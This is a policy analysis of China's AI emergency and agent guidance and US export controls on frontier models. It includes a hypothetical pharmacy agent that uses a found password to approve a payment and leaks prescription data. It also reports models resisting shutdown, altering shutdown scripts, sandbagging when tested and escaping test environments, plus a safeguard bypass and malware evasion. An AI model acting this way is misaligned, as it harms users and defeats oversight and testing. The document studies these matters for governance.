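At a Politburo study session on 28 February 2025, Xi placed AI risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention, food and drug safety and cybersecurity, and called for preventing harm before it occurs. AI Safety in China connects the session with the new National Emergency Response Plan (2025). The Party's Central Committee and the State Council had released the plan three days earlier to replace one from 2005.

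*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a foreign paper on China's preparations, notes that this plan puts AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and infers that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks.

The plan's own text supports the weaker conclusion that officials should watch for trouble from AI, and it does not indicate how serious that trouble might be. The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security events, and its examples of each do not include AI. AI is also absent from the duties of the CAC's Party office, which coordinates the response to cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents. The plan mentions AI only in a long list of things that officials should monitor, which also includes earthquakes, plant pests, unusual movements in financial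 markets, and where people are and how they move.

For most emergencies, the plan sets up four levels of warning, coloured from blue to red. Local governments issue them, using criteria from the State Council or a department it chooses. A red flood warning can lead to evacuations and closed schools. The plan contains no criteria for AI, so an official who learned that a widely used model had begun copying itself would have to decide whether that resembled a cyberattack, an industrial accident or none of the listed emergencies. The plan's general instruction to step up the response decisively when an extreme event is improbable but very dangerous would help.

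The May 2026 guidelines on agents come closer to a warning system for AI itself. They propose to "explore" ways to share information and issue alerts about agents' supply chains, meaning the models, plug-ins and outside services that agents depend on. "Explore" is the usual verb in Chinese policy for something that does not exist yet. The guidelines also call for regular identification of risks, early warning and intervention.

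Concordia AI runs its own public monitor of frontier models. According to headlines in its *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. An early-warning system should produce roughly this kind of signal, but Concordia AI is a private organisation, and a rise in its indices does not oblige developers or officials to act.

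### Emergency response

In September 2025 TC260 published a practice guide for AI emergencies. According to AI Safety in China, the guide covers harmful or illegal content, data security breaches, and attacks such as tampering with a model. It grades incidents on four levels, based on the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. For example, large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is a top-level incident, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is in the second level.

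The guide advises companies that provide AI services to form a response team, hold drills, and monitor the model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic in real time. When an incident occurs, they should classify it, contain it (if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model), and notify the regulator. Afterwards they should investigate and update their plans. According to the newsletter, this could later serve as a base for handling more dangerous incidents, but the guide does not mention loss of control. Because it is only guidance, the guide carries no penalty of its own for failing to notify the regulator.

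The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents. CAC measures in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report and most other companies four. The measures cover damage from faulty software as well as from attacks, so they can apply to a misbehaving AI system. Whether an incident must be reported depends on how much damage it does to networks, data or services, so a model that tried and failed to disable its own monitoring would probably go unreported.

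That omission is odd for a government that wants early warning, because failed attempts reveal dangers with the least harm. Airlines report near misses to learn from them before aircraft collide, and an AI rule could require similar reports.

A report from the World Internet Conference, an organisation with close ties to the CAC, proposed more ambitious procedures for use between countries, including shared testing platforms and emergency protocols under which governments would suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models. AI Safety in China observes that the report put far more weight on frontier risks than the conference's earlier publications. Chinese law does not yet give the country's own regulators a dedicated emergency procedure for suspending experiments or halting deployment.

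### The guidelines on AI agents

The agent guidelines of 8 May 2026 are formally "implementation opinions", so they are not binding. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) says they were issued because agents' high autonomy and far-reaching permissions have led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and out-of-control behaviour. It also cites the government's target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. Regulators are thus trying to make agents safer while the state pushes for their widespread use.

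The best-known passage is about the ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from agents' improper behaviour. A Reuters report in The Straits Times said the guidelines "require" developers to improve this ability. The Chinese sentence, which Sinocism prints beside a translation, is softer. It has no subject, appears in a section on building better tools, and calls for developing tools such as detectors of abnormal behaviour without naming anyone who must install them.

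The guidelines are more specific about decisions, distinguishing those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. An AI travel agent might compare flights by itself and ask before buying a ticket, but never consent to surgery for a sick traveller. The user should know what the agent decides on its own and keep the final say. Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes June 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats these boundaries as a key regulatory development with real consequences for compliance. The boundaries are not law, but this is sensible advice to a client because Chinese guidance often turns into rules.

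The user's final say is also hard to guarantee, because an agent may take several hundred steps in the time the user needs to read one notification. Unless the software pauses before an irreversible step, the user can object only after the agent has taken it.

Under the guidelines, sensitive sectors and key industries would face stricter treatment. The CAC and each sector's regulator are to determine where agents may operate, and to use filing, testing and product recalls. Entertainment and office agents would rely on self-assessment and rules set by platforms. Industry has begun writing its own standards, including the China Software Industry Association's voluntary *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025).

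### An agent that exceeds its permissions

Suppose a software company in Chengdu sells an ordering agent to a chain of 200 pharmacies. The agent may read stock levels and draft orders, but a manager has to approve every payment. One night the chain runs short of insulin. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old settings file, uses it to approve a payment, and sends customers' prescription records to an outside forecasting service to estimate how much to order. Nobody has attacked the system, and the agent has exceeded its permissions while trying to do its job.

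The company probably did not have to file the agent under the 2023 measures before selling it, because its customers are businesses, not the public. The underlying model may well have gone through filing for a public chatbot. In that case, testers checked how it answers questions about history and politics, but not whether it would use other people's passwords. Framework 3.0 has an appendix on managing the risks of agents and names the abuse of permissions as a risk, but the company can sell the product without following it. The May guidelines support mandatory standards for healthcare, so regulators could eventually require testing for an agent that handles medicines.

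The pharmacy chain's network logs, which the Cybersecurity Law requires, record the payment and the transfer of data during the night. The law does not require software that compares what the agent did with what it was allowed to do, so the problem may go unnoticed until an accountant arrives in the morning.

Once the accountant notices, the law requires the companies to activate their emergency plans and limit the damage. They would presumably cancel the password and switch the agent off. No specific AI rule requires the vendor to build an off switch that the agent cannot access, although Framework 3.0 describes models that changed or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down.

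The leaked prescriptions trigger the firmest duties. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, the chain must act immediately and notify the authorities, and it must normally tell its customers too. If the damage is large enough, the four-hour deadline for cybersecurity incidents also applies. If the agent had only approved the payment and sent no data, both duties might well not apply, even though it would have broken the same rule in the same way.

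Other pharmacies that use the same agent would want to know about this. A 2021 rule requires suppliers to report security flaws in network products to the industry ministry within two days. But an agent's tendency to use a password it happens to find may not count as such a flaw, and the alert system in the May guidelines is still only a proposal.

Recovery is largely up to the vendor, who should find the cause, retrain or restrict the agent and test it again. If the chain sues, it has to show more than a loss, because the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software, as Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Under this approach, the more autonomous the software is, the more care courts expect of developers and providers compared with users. The vendor's lawyers could cite the old password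 in the settings file in its defence.

| Step | What the rules ask for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and content tests | Assessment of services open to the public | Binding, but probably not for this agent |
| Testing whether the agent respects its permissions | Risk management under Framework 3.0 | Voluntary; mandatory standards possible in healthcare |
| Limits on what the agent may decide | User keeps the final say | Guidance without legal force |
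| Network monitoring and logs | Monitor the network and keep logs for six months | Binding |
| Spotting the unauthorised payment | Detection of abnormal behaviour | Guidance without legal force |
| Stopping the agent | Emergency plan and measures to limit damage | Binding in general; gap for a shutdown the agent cannot disable |
| Reporting the data leak | Notify the authorities and normally the customers | Binding |
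| Reporting an overreach that does little damage | Nothing specific | Gap |
| Warning other users of the agent | Alerts for agents' supply chains | Gap; a proposal so far |
| Repair and retesting | Review after the incident | Voluntary; recalls planned for sensitive sectors |
| Compensation | Provider pays if at fault | Binding |

### How far the rules reach frontier models

China's binding rules apply mostly to systems that have customers or users. A laboratory can train a frontier model, connect it to its own computers and let it write code for months, and the 2023 measures do not apply as long as it offers nothing to the public. Yet Framework 3.0 warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace and may exceed people's ability to predict and control it. If AI does exceed that ability, it will probably do so first inside a developer's own offices.

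Chinese AI rules focus on service providers and exempt research and the open release of models, according to an article in *Science* that AI Safety in China summarises. The lead drafters of two proposed Chinese AI laws wrote the article with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They present this approach as good for innovation, but recommend more caution with frontier models because misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks". They also ask Chinese developers for more transparent evidence that their safety measures work.

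Ethics review is the main exception to the focus on services. Trial measures from 2023 require an additional expert review before researchers develop highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve safety or health risks. The requirement could cover a surgical robot, but it is less clear whether it covers a general-purpose model whose uses have not been chosen. Newer AI ethics rules still lacked much of their operational detail in spring 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The title fairly summarizes Chinese priorities, since regulators had a firm rule for AI companions but only a list of concerns about agents.

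Many Chinese experts think this is the right order. According to Geopolitechs, they consider the usual stories about runaway agents unrealistic because the stories assume unlimited resources and permissions. People can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and, as a last resort, shut it down.

Four months after the guidelines, Framework 3.0 weakened that argument. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that kept working after being ordered to stop, models that deliberately performed worse or hid their actions when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of test environments into real systems. A spending limit at the bank still works against such a model if the model cannot change it, but a shutdown script on the same machine is less reliable because the model might be able to alter it. The behaviour also undermines testing before release, the part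 of the system that China has developed furthest, because a model that recognises a test may pass it and then behave differently in real use, such as in a pharmacy.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, acknowledges in its *AI Safety Governance Blue Book* (2026) that protective systems for AI are still at an exploratory stage, that testing is getting harder, and that traditional management methods do not fit AI well.

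For now, safety depends a good deal on developers, who can go well beyond the law but can also train a dangerous model without breaking it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards also let developers commission outside safety assessments, though China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

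### The missing AI law

A general AI law could close these gaps, but China has been moving slowly towards one. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. AI Safety in China reported that in July 2024 an official of the legislature indicated that lawmakers would proceed step by step and preferred to apply or amend existing laws. AI Safety in China also interpreted the 2025 plans as showing no urgency.

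The tone changed in 2026, when the State Council's plan for the year called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to the policy briefing *Standardising Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents*. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader law.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the NDRC, announced that China would accelerate "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports two lines of work. The first is a general law that would support the rest of the legal system. The second is a set of laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, together with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The report mentions no draft or date, and notes that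 China still has no national law devoted to AI.

Legal scholars have drafted their own AI laws, though none is an official bill. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a 2024 proposal that Zhang and Yang helped to write, sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a short "basic law" of general principles on which more specific rules could rest. The choice between these approaches matters for frontier models because a short law of principles would leave the hard questions to the CAC and the ministries, which have so far regulated services much more readily than research.

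The most promising phrase in Wang's announcement is "whole life cycle", because a model's life cycle begins with training, long before a buyer such as a pharmacy acquires it. If the new standards cover training and the law makes them compulsory, Chinese regulators would for the first time have a firm basis for checking a frontier model before anyone outside the laboratory uses it.

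## How the United States limits access to AI models

Like China, the United States has no general law on frontier models. It limits foreign access to them mainly through export controls, which officials designed for goods, software and technical plans. These controls are strictest for chips and patchy for models, and foreign access to models depends heavily on what AI companies decide themselves or arrange with the government.

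### Chips, and chips for rent

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For most of that time it applied a "presumption of denial", refusing a licence unless the seller could show why it should grant one. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this for the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS now reviews licence applications for those chips case by case.

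A company that wants to sell these chips must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that the company will ship no more than half as many of them to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are exported, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them over the internet. The presumption of denial still applies to more powerful chips and to sales to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries.

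Exporting the H200 to China under licence is still legal in late 2026, but few chips have arrived this way. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August. They also needed Chinese import licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, so both governments had to agree to each shipment. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China. This raises doubts about the whole licensing arrangement, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

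Chinese companies that could not buy chips could still rent them over the internet, because US law did not treat remote access as an export. For example, a developer in Beijing could train a model on chips that a data centre in Malaysia had bought lawfully. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold this kind of access to Chinese companies.

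A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since 19 November 2026, narrows the gap. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports advanced chips, to any country, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule counts a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and it treats companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo the same way.

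"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The January rule set its limit for a single chip at 21,000 units, so about 570 chips at that limit reach the threshold, which is a small cluster for a frontier developer. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between sites. Providers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

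The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. BIS is accepting public comments until January 2027 and may still adjust the rule.

### Model weights

The United States also briefly had a rule on model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the list of controlled technologies, as entry 4E091. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

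The entry would have affected rented chips too. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed that a cloud provider who rented out computing power for certain Chinese AI projects would end up exporting a controlled model. For example, if a Chinese company trained an advanced model on servers in Virginia, the rule presumed that the finished weights would eventually go to China and made the provider responsible for that export in advance.

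The Trump administration never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it and promised a formal repeal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Most of the rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the November 2026 rule removed it together with entry 4E091, although many accounts treat the May 2025 announcement as the repeal.

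The control list no longer has an entry for model weights. BIS can still restrict a particular model by notifying its developer, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a named export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a regulation. BIS used such letters to block chip sales to China before it sent one about a model.

### The companies' own terms

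US export controls do not generally prohibit companies from offering chatbots to the public in mainland China, but the leading American developers have chosen not to. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes mainland China or Hong Kong. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries not on its list.

In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. For example, a design studio in Singapore may not use Claude if a Shanghai company owns most of it. The restrictions are based on location and ownership, not nationality, so a Chinese citizen who works for a Singaporean bank may use Claude.

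These terms are contracts, so a user who breaks them risks losing an account rather than going to prison. People in China can also get around them by hiding their location or buying access from a reseller, and Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling its models, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes.

### Trusted partners and the June executive order

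Developers can also release a model only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies share information about software vulnerabilities. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece critical of what came next, the White House explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

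Companies can still decline the government's requests, but later events suggest that "voluntary" overstates their freedom to do so. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how another developer launched its new models on 26 June, releasing them first, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer called this a "short-term step". In July Kessler, who heads the licensing agency, BIS, told Congress that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

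### The order of 12 June

BIS had already used one of those tools when Kessler made his remark. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. It later emerged that the government was concerned about a method, reported by Amazon researchers, of getting past Fable 5's safeguards.

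The order applied to Canadians in Toronto, Indian engineers on work visas in San Francisco, and Anthropic's foreign employees, but not to US citizens or permanent residents.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, since a billing address shows only where a customer lives. Many requests also do not come from a person with a Claude account. The law firm alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) notes that businesses had built the models into their own tools. If a Brazilian accountant in Chicago clicked "summarise" in her employer's software, the software might send her document to Fable 5, and Anthropic would see only the employer's account.

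The company therefore switched both models off for everyone that day. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as noted by Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* and by the lawyers at Greenberg Traurig. The order was aimed at foreigners, but the shutdown also cut off Americans and the British government's AI Security Institute, which was in the middle of testing the models.

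On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the order, and whether other developers of similar models would get the same treatment. A customer sued five days later.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the list includes more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it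 "at any time".

The second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so for four days the public could not use the safer version, even though a German engineer at a listed power company could use the less restricted one.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. His statement, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but at first it restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations. Although the licence requirement had gone, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

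### What Anthropic agreed to

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also causes Fable 5 to pass more harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also committed to giving designated officials early access to any new model that significantly advances what AI can do in areas that matter for national security, so that they can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and share its reports on malicious users before publishing them. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and other developers on a common but voluntary security standard.

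Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher on the draft scale if it gives an attacker abilities that other tools do not offer, works for many kinds of attack, takes little skill to use, or is easy to find. The company and the government had no shared scale of this kind in June, when they disagreed about the Amazon report.

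These measures do not amount to a licence system. Anthropic announced the commitments in a blog post, and some of them continue testing arrangements that were nearly two years old. But the commitments go further than the executive order, which only invites companies to share their models.

### What changed for Chinese users

The order changed almost nothing for people in mainland China, because Anthropic did not serve them before 12 June and still does not. When the company said that Fable 5 was back for users "globally", it meant the countries on its list. Chinese citizens abroad, however, could use Fable 5 until the order came.

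| Who wants to use Fable 5 | 9–12 June | 12–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student in Shanghai | No: Anthropic's terms | No: terms and order | No: Anthropic's terms |
| A Singapore company with a Chinese majority owner | No: Anthropic's terms | No: terms and order | No: Anthropic's terms |
| A Chinese citizen at a Singaporean bank | Yes | No: order | Yes |
| A Chinese citizen on a student visa in California | Yes | No: order | Yes |
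| A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence | Yes | No: Anthropic had switched it off | Yes |
| A US citizen in Ohio | Yes | No: Anthropic had switched it off | Yes |

Nearly all of these people had no access to Mythos 5 throughout, except those who worked for one of the few organisations that Anthropic had chosen. Many of the people who lost access to models under the order were citizens of countries friendly to the United States, because they had been able to use the models before it.

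### Is an answer from a model an export?

When a nurse in Toronto asks Fable 5 about a drug interaction, a few paragraphs cross the border. Under the letter of 12 June, this counted as an export of Fable 5. Most lawyers who have examined that interpretation doubt that it fits the law.

One of the two provisions the letter cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person in every country, which includes people with no apparent link to Chinese military intelligence, such as the nurse in Toronto.

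The other provision is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had carried out the interagency consultation and given the public notice that a neighbouring paragraph of the statute calls for. Kessler told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because is-informed letters follow a different process from licence applications. His answer covers the regulation but does not obviously settle what the statute requires.

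Both provisions also apply only if somebody exports something. For foreigners inside the United States, the deemed export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, a term that the Harvard Law Review essay examines closely. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology to the foreign person. Seeing an item briefly does not necessarily do that, and potential access is not enough. Asking Fable 5 a question does not reveal its weights.

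The government could answer that distillation makes access almost as good as a release. The essay replies by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed export rule leaves out object code. If that possibility does not turn object code into a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not turn a chatbot's answers into one. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering. A simpler reason to agree with the essay is that a laboratory that distils Fable 5 gets a new model that imitates some of its behaviour, but does not learn any of Fable 5's weights.

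BIS's past statements also count against the letter. In 2009 the agency advised that a company that lets customers use its computers over the internet is providing a service, not exporting the computers. It issued further opinions in 2011 and 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency's position was that a company did not export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, provided that they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. This fairly describes API access. An agency may change its reading of the law, but BIS left the three opinions on its website, and according to Mayer Brown, BIS seems to assume in the letter that the power exists.

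On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's location. Supporters talk mainly about rented chips, but the definition is broad enough to cover a controlled model. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and was still pending at the end of June. The vote suggests that hundreds of members thought BIS needed more power than it had, but it does not prove that BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access, because legislators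 sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

The November rule on data centres did not settle whether remote access counts as an export, because BIS avoided the question. The rule requires a licence to export a chip, depending on how the chip will be used, and shipping a chip is clearly an export. That approach does not work for a model whose weights never leave the developer's servers. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without overturning it.

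### Rozenshtein's alternative

The government may have a better argument. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers what happens if the controlled technology is the individual answer rather than the weights or the running model. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model explains to a user in Minsk how to complete such software, the explanation may be controlled technology. Nobody would need to argue about "release", because the user plainly receives the answer.

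The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter named the two models but did not identify particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help to build. BIS has also said that potential access is not a release, and answers the model has not yet written are only potential access. Rozenshtein himself acknowledges that the theory could justify a total ban only if the model's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the filters were that weak.

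His theory seems the most promising basis for a future rule, which would be much narrower than the June order. BIS could name the kinds of information that need a licence and leave developers to block them, and the nurse in Toronto would keep access to her chatbot.

The US government might also be able to limit access to AI models through sanctions law, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", and a chatbot's written answers may well qualify.

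### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion was well placed to sue because it is an American company that builds its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion asked the court to set the order aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

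Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm's notice, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never ruled, and whether the order was lawful remains unsettled. That uncertainty favours the government. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and the order lasted eighteen days, less time than a court needs to decide a new question of law. The next developer to receive such a letter will also have to decide whether to obey before a court can rule.

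*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the US government has a centre for testing frontier models but no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. This makes it hard to predict what might trigger a restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security might act only when a model adds to what attackers can already do, or it might act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if many other models have it too. The second approach would cover nearly every frontier model.

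### Three cases

The rules are easier to compare when applied to particular people. Each of these cases involves an American model and is set in early December 2026.

A programmer in Shanghai can download the weights of an open-weight model from an American website without a licence. The developer doesn't need one either, because the export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has published for everyone. If an employee of an American laboratory instead sends her the secret weights of a closed model, the transfer is an export. Under the 2025 rule, it would have needed a licence if the model was advanced enough. Since BIS deleted entry 4E091, whether it needs one depends on who she is and what she plans to do. A transfer to a Chinese military intelligence body would still need a licence, and so would any transfer of a model that is the subject of an is-informed letter. Otherwise,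 the laboratory's main protection may be trade secrets law, even though the government treated such a file as a national security matter in June.

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa helps run the servers of a laboratory in San Francisco and can copy a model's weights. This is the easiest case for lawyers, since the weights are the technology itself and giving him access to them probably counts as a release. It would be a deemed export to China. If he had since become a Canadian citizen, it would be a deemed export to Canada, because his most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines the country. But a deemed export needs a licence only when a direct export to that country would, and the control list currently has no entry for weights. Between 12 and 26 June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let him work on Mythos 5. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep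 out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Suppose an analyst in Singapore asks Fable 5 about quarterly sales figures through the API and receives an answer. BIS has traditionally taken the view that this exports nothing except perhaps the answer, which is not controlled technology. Under the June order, her question would have needed a licence, and it would need one again if BIS sent another letter. The November rule made Singapore one of the places where advanced chips need a licence, but it does not affect her question. If her employer has a Chinese majority owner, Anthropic's terms exclude it from access, but US export law ordinarily does not. If the employer instead rents a thousand advanced chips in Singapore to train its own model, a supplier that knows what the chips are for must now seek permission from the US government first.

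## The American national-security case for limiting access

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reasons when he ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A month later, Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, gave one to the South China Morning Post: "We do not want cyberattacks on our critical infrastructure." He said the same about allies' infrastructure, as Seth (2026) reports in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks ...*. Helberg leads Pax Silica, an initiative signed by 22 other countries and the European Union to exclude China from AI supply chains.

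Besides warning of cyberattacks, American officials and AI companies argue that strong models could serve Chinese military intelligence, that access lets Chinese developers copy American models, and that limits preserve an American lead. In each case it is easier to show the danger than to show that a particular limit reduces it.

### Attackers and software flaws

There is good evidence that AI models help attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders used to gain time when they identified a hacking tool, because a person had to build a new one. In another case, criminals associated with the extortion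 group ShinyHunters went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

These attackers all used Claude models weaker than Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on the two stronger ones. Stronger models would presumably help attackers more, so the cases support Helberg's worry. But the attackers already got plenty of help from models the June order did not cover.

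Nationality is also a poor way to identify attackers. For about three weeks, the criminals in one campaign used an API key stolen from a software vendor. Requests made with a stolen key appear to the AI company to come from the key's owner, so a ban on foreign users does not stop a foreigner who has stolen an American firm's key. It also does not stop an American extortionist, who would not need to steal a key to get around it.

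The usual alternative to limiting access is for developers to watch for misuse and block it. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that the leading US companies do this with "mixed success" and must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. This gives officials a reasonable argument for not relying entirely on a company's own filters.

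### What the Amazon report showed

The Amazon researchers whose report prompted the June order had got past Fable 5's safeguards by wording their requests so that the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that the administration told Anthropic about the bypass and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a minor risk and refused to fix it. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026) reported the post and a claim from a person close to the White House that Amazon itself had alerted the government.

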